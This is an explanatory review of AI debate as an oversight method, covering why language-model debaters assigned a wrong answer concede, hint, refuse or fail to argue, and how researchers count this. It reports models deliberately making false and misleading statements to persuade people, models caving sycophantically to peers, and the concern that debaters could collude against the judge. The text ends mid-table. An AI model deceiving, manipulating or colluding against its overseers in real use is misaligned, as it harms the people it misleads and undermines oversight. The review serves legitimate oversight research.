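# Self-defeating responses in AI debate: why language-model debaters undermine their own side, and what reduces it

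## How AI debate works and why one side defends a wrong answer

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than the people who check their work. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers test the method on questions with a known answer, so one of the models usually has to defend a false one. That model often writes that its answer is wrong, hints at it, or quotes evidence that refutes it, which makes the judge's decision easy. In a table of results, a correct decision reached this way looks the same as a success for debate.

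### Answers the judge can't check

Most chat assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People score or rank a model's responses, a second model learns to imitate those ratings, and the first model then learns to give responses that the second rates highly. People tend to prefer honest responses, so this training makes models somewhat more honest. But Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters can't tell true responses from false ones, RLHF will train a model merely to sound truthful.

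Debate is an older answer to the same worry. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't do others themselves but can recognise when they are done well, such as a robot's backflip. On still harder questions, an answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to spot. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, and so might the reply. In debate, two equally strong systems keep attacking each other's latest point until they reach something small enough for the judge to check. All three researchers worked at OpenAI, whose announcement of 3 May 2018, also titled *AI safety via debate*, presented the method as a possible way to train systems on tasks beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences.

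### The 2018 proposal

In the original debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. One agent wins and the other loses, and each agent's only goal is to win. After training, people can use an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

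Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's last claim. Under the original rules, a debater who drops their answer loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost immediately, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

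The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that's true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The researchers call the truth of this claim an empirical matter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later the same year, makes the slightly different assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying, and asks whether this holds outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check.

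There is also a mathematical argument for optimism. Let H be a judge that can only run quick checks, meaning checks that take time polynomial in the length of the question q. If one model gives the judge evidence x, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

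Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number and how many there are up to half of it. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after a manageable number of steps they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It also holds only for optimal play, and a liar who concedes at the first challenge isn't playing optimally.

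### Why experimenters assign the sides

In the 2018 game, each agent picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues count this as a safety advantage because neither agent is assigned to fool the human.

Their own experiments drop it, though. In the main one, two players see an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, sees only the six pixels that the players reveal. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it has to name in advance. The classifier identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time when the pixels came from a debate. The liar was a search algorithm with full access to the judge. It tried all nine false digits on every image, and the experimenters gave it the win if any of them worked.

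Irving and colleagues justify including a liar by reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent with enough training should end up honest. They also sketched a game for people in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. They recommend assigning the sides in that game at random, since two human players might otherwise both tell the truth simply because they prefer to.

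Language models raise much the same difficulty. If two copies of a model have the same information and each argues for whatever it believes, they will mostly agree, and the judge's score will measure how often the model is right. The experimenter wants to know whether a judge can find the truth when someone argues well against it, because debate is meant for situations where a model is mistaken or dishonest and nobody around can tell. So the experimenter gives each debater an answer to defend, called its assigned answer, whether or not it is correct. The debater with the incorrect answer is on the wrong side.

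### One debate, from question to verdict

An experiment also needs debaters who know more than the judge. Irving and colleagues noted that existing systems were mostly weaker than people, and suggested giving debaters more knowledge than the judge instead of better reasoning. Michael and colleagues did this with QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on long texts, by letting only the debaters read the story. Most of the debaters were competitive debaters from New York University, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used language models for all the debating, mainly GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which have both long since been replaced.

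Both groups chose science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books. The median story in the later study was about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A judge can't guess what happens in an obscure story, and in 91% of the earlier study's debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of those given 45 seconds with the text got right. They also liked QuALITY because the debater defending the wrong answer can find plenty to quote in a long story.

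One of their debates goes like this:

1. **The question and two answers.** QuALITY offers four options per question. The experimenters keep the correct one and the best distractor, which is the incorrect option that annotators rated most plausible.
2. **The assignment.** Each debater receives the story, the rules and its assigned answer. Apart from that answer the two prompts are the same. In real use nobody would know which side to give a special prompt to, and a difference in wording might also leak the truth to the judge.
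3. **Three rounds of speeches.** The debaters write simultaneously, each seeing only the earlier rounds. Before a speech, a debater can think in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. The prompt asks for an opening statement in the first round, an attack on the opponent's case in the second and a rebuttal in the third. Speeches have a limit of 150 words, so the judge reads at most 900.
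4. **The quotes.** Debaters can quote the story, and a simple program checks each quote against the text and labels it verified or unverified. One debater, arguing that a narrator had no admiration for a supposed alien named Gorb, quoted his brusque "Good-by, Mr. Gorb."
5. **The verdict.** The judge, under instructions to trust only verified quotes, picks one of the two answers. Model judges tend to favour an answer for its position on the page, so the experimenters run them twice with the order swapped.

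Three rounds was a judgement call by Khan and colleagues, who found it the minimum for a reasonable amount of interaction, with time to attack and defend. In the earlier study, the debaters took turns after their opening statements, and the judge could ask questions and end the debate when another round no longer seemed worthwhile.

### Consultancy, the comparison

To test whether judges do better with two opposing debaters than with one expert, both groups also ran a protocol that Michael and colleagues call consultancy. A single model, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer, and the judge may question it. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right on half the questions. Consultants get twice the word limit of a debater to keep the total amount of argument equal.

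Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a person who lacks the facts relies on a single expert who has them but might not report them truthfully. An RLHF-trained model might occasionally mislead people without being told to, whereas the consultant is told to mislead in half of all sessions. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat this baseline, and the natural explanation is that the opponent exposes what a lone consultant could hide.

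### Keeping score

Researchers use three numbers to describe how a debate went.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, so computing it requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues measure it on debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has a stronger debater.

Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, and the experimenters average the two results. Measuring win rate doesn't require an answer key, but the two debaters must differ, because a model that debates a copy of itself wins half the time by construction.

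An Elo rating turns many such win rates into one skill score. The system comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated debater's chance to about 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 91%. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and fitted the ratings that best matched the observed win rates, with plain Claude 2.1 set at zero. The debater in their main human trial was GPT-4-Turbo, with a scoring model choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. Its rating was 141, which gives it a predicted win rate of about 69% against plain Claude 2.1. Because they had an answer key, they could also fit two ratings per model, one for defending the right answer and one for defending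 the wrong answer, and compare them.

### Both sides have to try

These numbers say little about the judge unless both debaters are trying to win. In the 2018 proposal, training takes care of that: each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning, and one that gave up defensible positions would lose reward for it. The language models in the main QuALITY experiments had no such training. They were general-purpose assistants that had come through RLHF, and a prompt told them to win. (Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts adds some pressure, but it can only choose among speeches that the model was willing to write.)

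*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how debate and three other oversight games change as the models on either side become more capable. It lists as a limitation that its simple form of debate "assumes that both debaters will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". Two advanced models could instead collude to deceive the judge, a concern the paper leaves out of scope.

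The assumption can also fail if one side argues weakly. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility about their human debaters, who may "give up too easily" on the wrong side, in which case some of the judges' high accuracy came from the liars' mistakes. Khan and colleagues have a similar reservation about models. They write that RLHF leaves models tending to be honest, and that it's unclear whether debate would work on deceptive ones. It's also hard to tell from the transcripts how much a weak liar helped the judge. Michael and colleagues explain that someone would have to invent a better lie than the debater did, then guess whether the judge would have believed it or the honest side would have failed to answer it.

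## What counts as a self-defeating response

A self-defeating response is one in which a debater admits, hints or gives reason to believe that its assigned answer is wrong. The term comes from Khan and colleagues, who noticed that their debaters and consultants often gave up the incorrect answers they had to defend, and who called this a self-defeating bias. They say that a model "concedes" when it abandons its assigned answer. They also describe models that pointed out errors in their own solutions, admitted to being on the wrong side, or refused to argue for a falsehood at all.

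Under this definition, whether a response is self-defeating depends on what it gives the judge, not on the debater's intentions or the truth of the assigned answer. A debater assigned the correct answer can therefore defeat itself too, though Khan and colleagues found concessions far more common among debaters assigned the wrong answer.

### Five forms, shown on one question

A small algebra example shows the range of self-defeating responses. The integers modulo 15 are the numbers from 0 to 14, with the rule that any sum of 15 or more wraps around, so 12 + 6 = 18 becomes 3. The order of a number is the smallest number of copies of it that add up to 0. For 6, the running totals are 6, 12, 3, 9 and 0, so the order is 5. You can also calculate the order as 15/gcd(6, 15), where gcd(6, 15) is the greatest common divisor of 6 and 15. That divisor is 3, so the order is 15/3 = 5.

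A debater assigned to argue that the order is 3 can make a decent attempt. It might write that 6 and 15 share the factor 3, and that this shared factor is the order. The mistake is plausible because the greatest common divisor is 3 and does appear in the formula, so a judge who only half remembers the formula could believe it. (Asking a model to find a plausible mistake like this before it argues is one way to reduce concessions.) The speeches in the table, all constructed for illustration, instead undermine the debater's own side.

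| Form | Constructed speech by the debater assigned 3 | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit concession | "I set out to defend 3, but 15/gcd(6, 15) is 5, so my opponent is right." | Will |
| Hint | "On my side's reading the order is 3, although the usual formula may not agree." | Mostly will |
| Non-advocacy | "The order of any number here has to divide 15, so it must be 1, 3, 5 or 15." | Mostly will |
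| Evidence that accidentally helps the opponent | "The order is the number of 6s that take us back to 0. Three 6s make 18, which is 3 modulo 15, so the order is 3." | Skill |
| Refusal to argue | "I can't write an argument for this answer, because it would mislead the reader." | Will |

A failure of "will" here means that the speech isn't an attempt to win, whatever is going on inside the model. A failure of skill is a botched attempt to win. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same debater with far more ability at algebra and argument. It would no longer offer the judge a sum that comes to 3 when it needs 0, but it might well still concede or refuse, since it would be even better at working out that the order is 5.

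Non-advocacy is easy to overlook because nothing in the speech is false or apologetic. The algebra in the table's example is correct, but it leaves 3 and 5 equally open, and a judge who expects a case for 3 will notice that there isn't one. Working out 5 without ever mentioning 3 is also non-advocacy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, make the same distinction between concession and non-advocacy. In their experiments, an adviser chats with a participant about a question in physics, probability or logic and is supposed to argue for an assigned answer. Some advisers explicitly reversed their position, which the researchers count as concession, and others never took up the assigned position, which they call non-compliance. Both human and language-model advisers had this kind of trouble. I've labelled non-advocacy "mostly"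 a failure of will because a debater could also have misunderstood its task.

Hints are harder to identify because careful writers hedge even when they are right. A fair check is to have the same model defend the other answer, 5, and see whether it hedges as much. If it writes "may" and "on my side's reading" for both answers, the judge can't use those phrases to tell which one is correct.

A refusal counts as self-defeating only if the judge sees it. Claude 2.1 occasionally declined, on ethical grounds, to revise an argument after a critic had commented on it, and Khan and colleagues used the unrevised version. If the refusal had appeared in the transcript, it would have shown the judge which debater was defending the wrong answer, even without a stated reason, because the opponent hadn't refused.

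In practice, a debater that lacks the skill or material to argue its side can seem to lack the will. Khan and colleagues warn against using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, because a persuasive proof of a wrong answer can be very hard to write. A debater that can't find one may concede, or point out the errors it had to introduce to reach its assigned answer. Jones and colleagues similarly found that some incorrect positions were hard for advisers to maintain coherently. Before their last experiment, they dropped the six questions on which the model conceded most.

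Their data on human advisers show how hard it is to separate the two causes from results alone. On the final question of that experiment, advisers arguing for a false answer persuaded the participant 43% of the time if they had originally chosen that answer themselves, and 26% of the time if they had originally rejected it. The statistical support for this difference is borderline, and even a firm result wouldn't show whether the second group tried less hard or had fewer good arguments.

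### Giving ground, being refuted and arguing badly

Debaters can grant a point without giving up their side. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, Bob can accept that an ordinary passport would arrive too late, because an expedited one wouldn't. The debater assigned 3 could likewise write, "My opponent is right that the order must divide 15, and 3 does." The same fact appears in the non-advocacy example, but here the debater uses it to support the assigned answer, and granting it may make the debater seem fair.

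A response is self-defeating if the debater's assigned answer could not be right once the judge accepts everything the debater has granted. Suppose a debater is assigned to argue that an element's order is 3. It can grant that the order must divide 15, because 3 divides 15. But if it grants that the order equals 15/gcd(6, 15), which is 5, the response is self-defeating even if the debater goes on to insist on 3.

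A debater can also lose because its opponent argued well. If the opponent writes that three 6s make 18, and that 18 isn't a multiple of 15, the judge has a decisive reason to reject 3. That reason came from the opponent rather than the debater assigned 3, which is how debate should work. A reader can check who supplied the reason by reading the losing debater's speeches without the opponent's. If those speeches contain no case against 3, the opponent supplied it.

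Sometimes a debater is refuted and then concedes. For example, the opponent refutes the claim that the order is 3, and in the next round the debater writes that it must be 5 after all. This is still a concession, but it probably affected the result less than one in the opening speech would have, because the judge already had enough reason to reject 3.

A response is self-defeating if it gives the judge a reason to disbelieve the debater who made it. An argument can be weak without doing this. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater on the right side had chosen its quotes poorly, and in 26% it hadn't responded adequately to its opponent. A debater that overlooks its best passage, for example, only leaves the judge with too few reasons to believe it.

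### Changing an answer in cooperative debate

Much of the research on "multi-agent debate" concerns a different protocol, in which several models answer the same question independently, read one another's answers and may revise their own over a few rounds. A majority vote or a judge then settles the group's answer. No model is assigned an answer, and the aim is for the group to reach the correct one. If a model first works out 3 for the order of 6, then reads a peer's list of running totals and switches to 5, the protocol has worked, but the same switch would be a concession if the model were a debater assigned to defend 3.

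The fault in cooperative debate is caving, which means switching answers without a good reason. Researchers call this sycophancy. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, read debate transcripts and found that models often dropped a correct answer and copied another model's confident but wrong solution. They count a model as sycophantic if it switches to a peer's incorrect answer without adding any new reasoning. If the model adds a new step and is still wrong, they treat that as an ordinary mistake. By this measure, 28% of debates among three copies of Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, contained sycophantic rounds.

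Srivastava and colleagues wrote a prompt to reduce caving. Each model must first explain why its current answer could be wrong, then identify a flaw, or a step it can't verify, in the reasoning of exactly two peers. It may then change its answer only if it supplies at least one new reasoning step. This is sensible for a group that wants the right answer, but in a debate with assigned answers, the first instruction would require both sides to produce self-defeating responses.

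*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in multi-agent debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. Read literally, this would include a debater that was assigned to defend 3 but drops it just to be agreeable. But not every concession can be deference to the opponent. In the QuALITY debates, the two sides write their opening speeches simultaneously, so a debater that concedes in the first round hasn't yet read its opponent's speech.

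Yao and colleagues look at debates that begin in disagreement with at least one model holding the correct answer. They say that disagreement has collapsed if the models don't all end up agreeing on that answer:

collapse rate = (such debates that don't end in correct agreement) / (all such debates).

On CommonsenseQA, a set of commonsense questions, the collapse rate was 86% for two copies of Llama 3.3 70B without a judge and 49% for three. These figures overstate how often correct models give in, because a debate also counts as collapsed if the correct model keeps its answer to the end but its peer doesn't switch to it.

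A second measure, how often a model abandons a correct answer during a disagreement, is more relevant. It had a correlation of 0.90 with a sycophancy score that GPT-5-mini gave each model. Some of that correlation was built in, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for models that changed their responses to match others. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models abandon correct answers by echoing their peers.

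Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable the models were, using eight prompts that ranged from "troublemaker", which puts independent reasoning first, to "peacemaker", which puts harmony ahead of accuracy. Highly agreeable groups generally did worst. The best combinations tended to mix troublemakers and peacemakers, although a pair of different models did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. In a cooperative group, some readiness to yield is useful because it lets a model adopt a peer's correct answer, but yielding to a wrong peer makes the group less accurate. A debater with an assigned answer gets no such benefit from yielding on the main question, although its concession helps the judge get the answer right if the assigned answer is wrong.

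### Hard cases

A response can be self-defeating even when the debater sincerely argues for its side. For example, a debater that has to show that a ship's captain abandoned his crew might quote a line in which he turns back to fetch them. Khan and colleagues list such inadvertent support for the opponent among the common faults of their debaters, alongside repeated quotes and quotes that aren't in the story. An accurate quote makes the mistake worse, because the judge is instructed to trust verified quotes.

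But a debater might quote the same line on purpose, to argue that the captain turned back only for the ship's cargo. If the opponent was going to use the line anyway, raising it first could be the best move. I would count this speech as self-defeating only if its explanation plainly doesn't fit the words it quotes.

"Grounds" for disbelief here means material in the speech that counts against the assigned answer, not every mistake a careful judge might catch. Otherwise a debater on the wrong side would always defeat itself, since every argument that the order of 6 is 3 contains a mistake (the order is 5). The shared-factor argument relies on a false rule, and the judge needs outside knowledge to reject it. But in the accidental blunder in the table, the debater says that the total must return to 0 and then reports a total of 3, so the judge can reject the argument from the speech alone.

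That blunder would be a borderline case without its first sentence. "Three 6s make 18, which is 3 modulo 15, so the order is 3" might persuade a judge who doesn't know what an order is, but would lose the debate before a judge who does. It seems better to classify such speeches by their content, though this requires understanding the subject. If they were classified by the judge's reaction, the same words would be self-defeating in one experiment and harmless in another.

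An admission in the scratchpad doesn't count as self-defeating, because the judge never sees it. A debater can write privately that the order is 5 and then present the shared-factor argument to the judge with complete confidence. Experimenters need the debater on the wrong side to lie this competently.

Finally, a speech can reveal which side is wrong without containing any reason to doubt the answer. When Khan and colleagues had debaters rewrite their drafts in response to a critic, the debater on the wrong side was more likely to mention the critique, so they discarded drafts that contained the word "critique". A judge who had read hundreds of transcripts might learn to treat "the critique suggests" as a sign of the wrong side, but someone reading a single debate would see only an odd phrase. This is better treated as an information leak in the experiment than as a self-defeating response.

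## How often it happens and how it is counted

The rate at which debaters defeat themselves depends on the model, the questions, the prompt and what the researcher counts. Khan and colleagues write in one appendix that their debaters and consultants often conceded when arguing for the wrong side, and in another that self-defeating behaviour is rare on QuALITY. Both can be true if most of the concessions came on other datasets. They also report that concessions affected an extra 3% of the questions after they reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, which shows how sensitive the rate is to wording but doesn't give the overall rate.

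Jones and colleagues made the most detailed count. Their study shows how much a count can miss, although it is about advisers who tried to persuade one person at a time, not debaters.

### Reading, tagging and checking for advocacy

The simplest method is to read transcripts. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers judge their own debates without knowing the answer. They noticed self-defeating speeches this way and then changed the prompt to prevent them. A reader can recognise a hint or a damaging quote that nobody thought to list beforehand. But reading is slow, and the findings depend on which transcripts researchers choose. Khan and colleagues systematically read the transcripts for the 161 human judgements, out of 953, in which the judge picked the wrong answer. When the debater on the wrong side concedes, the judge usually gets the answer right, so a sample of wrong judgements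 will contain few such concessions.

A second method, quick enough for thousands of transcripts, is to have a person or a model tag each transcript in which a debater explicitly reverses its position. In cooperative debate, where models hold their own answers, researchers can also compare each model's first and last choice. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) does both. When the experimenters forced one model to disagree, the model it disagreed with changed its chosen option in 7.7% of cases, and a judge model found a changed conclusion in 6.7%. One of the models that faced this forced disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B, also became less committed to what it had argued before. Its endorsement score fell by 1.22 points, compared with 0.50 in ordinary debates. Evidently, a model can lose confidence in its position without changing it enough for either measure to count.

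A count of reversals doesn't show what caused them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates models that reconsider from models that conform to their peers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the share of answers that changed through self-reflection ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. So a debater that concedes after its opponent's speech may not have conceded because of it.

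The third method is to check whether each speech argues for the assigned answer. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), an evaluator model rates every message from 0 to 100 on whether it attempts to persuade in the assigned direction, regardless of whether the attempt works. A score of 50 means some parts of the message do. The rating can identify refusals, non-advocacy and half-hearted speeches that a tag for reversals would miss. But the score measures effort, so a debater that tries to argue its case but uses a quote that refutes that case could still score highly.

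Researchers then have to decide whether to score the failures. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), the judge first checks that the persuader kept to its task, and gives no effectiveness score if it strayed far. The scores therefore leave out the persuaders that strayed far, and don't show how many there were. Scores that include the failures mix ability with willingness, as *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) concludes after comparing nine automated measures of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between measures by about a quarter. A low win rate on the wrong side is therefore a poor measure of how often debaters concede.

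The rate also depends on whether concessions are counted per speech or per debate. Suppose a debater on the wrong side has a 2% chance of conceding in each speech, and its opponent never concedes. Then 1% of all speeches contain a concession, but over three rounds about 6% of debates do (1 − 0.98³). The share of debates is more useful for judging an experiment, because one concession can settle a whole debate.

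### Four experiments with one adviser and one listener

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those five again. Each discussion lasted up to five minutes.

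The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record of right or wrong advice. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the experimenters measured how often the participant switched. The language-model advisers' prompt authorised them to lie, explained that participants had consented to possible deception, and told them never to change the answer they were arguing for.

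| Experiment | Adviser | What varied | How often the adviser succeeded in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Track record; participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 95% if always right before, 80% if right half the time, 61% if always wrong |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | Track record; participants didn't learn the correct answers | 90%, 88% and 89% in the same order |
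| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Track record, feedback, and a conversation or a one-line hint | In conversations with feedback, 67% if always right before and 21% if always wrong; without feedback, 38% and 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 or another participant | Type of adviser and track record; always with feedback | GPT-5: 90% if always right before, 55% if right half the time; people: 51% and 45% |

People adjusted to a bad adviser only when someone told them the correct answers. Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint. In the third experiment, 42% of participants switched after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%.

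This is one-to-one persuasion, which is closer to consultancy than to debate because nobody argues for the other answer. It differs from consultancy on QuALITY because these listeners had already answered the question, and in half of the first four conversations the adviser agreed with them. The concession rates below don't transfer directly to debate, where a debater always faces opposition but, on QuALITY, can quote from a long story.

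### When the advisers conceded

The researchers saw the model abandon its position in early tests, so they changed the prompt to make this rarer. They kept the remaining concessions in their main results, as part of how AI systems behave in practice. They then had GPT-5.5 tag all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments.

The language models conceded in 119 of their conversations, or 4.0%. They conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they had been assigned a false answer to defend, but in only 1 of the 1,467 where the assigned answer was true. When a participant initially disagreed with the model, the model won them over 71% of the time if it didn't concede and 8% of the time if it did.

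When assigned a false answer, the model conceded more often if the participant initially disagreed with it (11.0% of conversations) than if they agreed (2.6%). But about a fifth of the concessions came in the model's first message, and in 14 cases it corrected a participant who had believed the false answer it was supposed to defend.

The concessions were also concentrated in a few questions. In the question that drew the most, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the participant has to say when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, since one more doubling fills it. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time, and this question accounted for 48% of all concessions by language models. Eleven of the 30 questions produced none.

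The published percentages imply that removing the sourdough question lowers the rate for false answers from 8.0% to about 4.5%, so the 8.0% depends as much on this set of questions as on the models.

Concessions also became more common during a session, rising from 0.8% of first conversations to 9.0% of fifth ones. When the assigned answer was false, they rose from 1.9% to 13.3%. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less well as the text they have to keep track of gets longer. But in the third experiment, the fifth conversation was also harder, because the adviser always had to argue for a false answer to the question that the participant was most confidently right about. Those conversations largely explain why the model conceded more often in that experiment (8.1%) than in the first two (3.0%), and they probably also explain some of the rise within sessions.

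### What the concession tag missed

GPT-5.5 applied the concession tag when an adviser gave up, conceded or changed its mind. An adviser that never argued for its assigned answer had no position to reverse, so it might not receive the tag. The instructions for tagging deception also stated that it did not matter whether the adviser argued for its position.

Jones and colleagues noticed the gap while checking the concession tag, and ran a second pass to look for non-advocacy. They found it in 3.5% of conversations with language-model advisers and 9.1% of those with human advisers. The concession tag had caught only 30% of these cases for the models and 39% for the humans. About 6.5% of the language-model conversations had a concession, non-advocacy or both, compared with 4.0% that had a concession. For human advisers, the figures were about 12% and 6.4%.

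The missing cases matter because not arguing for an answer was nearly as damaging as conceding. When the participant initially disagreed, language models succeeded 68% of the time if they argued for their answer and 18% if they didn't. For people, the figures were 54% and 3%.

Non-advocacy was less concentrated on false answers than concession was. It appeared in 5.4% of language-model conversations with a false assigned answer and 1.5% of those with a true one. That 1.5% is about 22 conversations, compared with a single concession on the true side. A model has little reason to avoid defending a true answer, so some of these 22 may be misunderstandings or mistakes by the tagger.

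The concession tag itself is also somewhat unreliable. Two of the researchers independently coded 140 conversations and agreed about concession in 96% of them. But concessions are so rare that two people could agree most of the time by marking almost nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa was 0.48, which implies that the two raters would agree about 92% of the time by chance. If they marked similar numbers of conversations, each marked about six, and they agreed on only about three of those. The difference between a 4% and a 5% concession rate is therefore too small to rely on, but disagreements on this scale couldn't produce the difference between 118 concessions on false answers and 1 on true ones.

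All 140 conversations came from the third experiment, so nobody checked the tag on GPT-5 or on human advisers. The paper's reliability figures also don't cover the later tag for non-advocacy.

### No concessions in 702 conversations

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations. Removing the six worst questions, including the sourdough one, probably explains some of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its conversations where the assigned answer was false.

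GPT-5 had a false answer to defend in only about 230 of the 702 conversations, partly because half of the track records in this experiment were entirely truthful by design. At GPT-4.5's rate, you would expect 10 or 11 concessions in those 230 conversations. GPT-5 made none, which is unlikely to be luck. If the conversations are treated as independent, this result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

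GPT-5 probably conceded less than GPT-4.5 on these questions. Jones and colleagues think it may follow instructions more strictly. When arguing for falsehoods, GPT-5 made false statements about as often as GPT-4.5 (in 96% of conversations, compared with 97%) and misleading statements more often (84%, compared with 66%).

This still doesn't settle whether newer models have stopped giving self-defeating responses. GPT-5 never had to defend the false answers that had caused the most trouble, and it never faced an opponent with a prepared case. The participants were also adults recruited online, whereas those in the first three experiments were psychology students. A count of zero on a tag for explicit reversals is also weak evidence about hints or non-advocacy.

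Experimenters still take precautions against self-defeating responses. For example, the debater prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Such a ban does not always work, since GPT-4.5 undermined its own side despite having one.

### Whether concessions explain the advantage of truth

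If advisers mostly concede when they are defending falsehoods, truth will look more persuasive than it is. To test how much this affected their results, Jones and colleagues used only conversations in which the adviser's track record didn't determine whether its current answer was true, and in which the participant initially disagreed. That left 677 conversations with language models, in which the models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones.

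Only 12 of these conversations contained a concession. Without them, the success rates were 81% and 73%, and the p-value for the difference rose from 0.011 to 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated effect shrank by about a fifth, from 0.55 to 0.43 in log-odds. Also removing the few remaining cases of non-advocacy changed almost nothing. Concessions therefore seem to explain a modest part of the advantage in this sample. However, the sample leaves out the fifth conversations of the third experiment, where many of the concessions occurred.

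Even that may overstate their effect. A model might concede because the participant knows the subject well and argues stubbornly, and it would probably have lost that conversation anyway. Deleting the conversation then removes a real success for the truth. The researchers therefore treat the reduced figure as a lower bound on the advantage truth would have if advisers never conceded.

Another of their findings got stronger without the concessions, so concessions can't have produced it. Truth had an advantage of only about 1 percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

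Human advisers succeeded 59% of the time with true answers and 34% with false ones. Excluding the 17 conversations in which they conceded raised these rates only slightly, to 61% and 37%.

### People who argued against their own answer

Human advisers conceded in 39 of their 614 conversations, and 41% of those concessions came in the adviser's first message. All the advisers had answered the questions before taking on the role, and in 48% of conversations they were assigned the answer they had rejected.

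In the fifth conversation, the debaters succeeded about as often when arguing for their own original answer (50%) as when arguing against it (48%). These averages hide a large difference between true and false answers.

| Adviser's position | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| For their own original answer | 56% | 43% |
| Against their own original answer | 74% | 26% |

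People did worst when they argued for falsehoods they had rejected, and best when they argued for truths they had initially got wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard, mentally or socially, to make a good case for something they believe is false.

But the questions may also explain some of the difference. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, so an adviser who argued against their own answer was also arguing against one the two had shared. In the 26% group, both people had originally been right. A question that both people get right is probably easier than most, and its false answer would be harder to defend whatever the adviser believed.

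## Why a debater weakens its own side

False answers that people reject are often also hard to defend, which makes causes difficult to separate in research on models too. Suppose a debater concedes on an easy arithmetic question. There are several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions: its training may have taught it to correct mistakes, it may have found no good argument, its opponent may have pressed it, or the assigned answer may conflict with the one it would give if asked directly.

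| Explanation | Self-defeating responses should be most common | They should be rarer |
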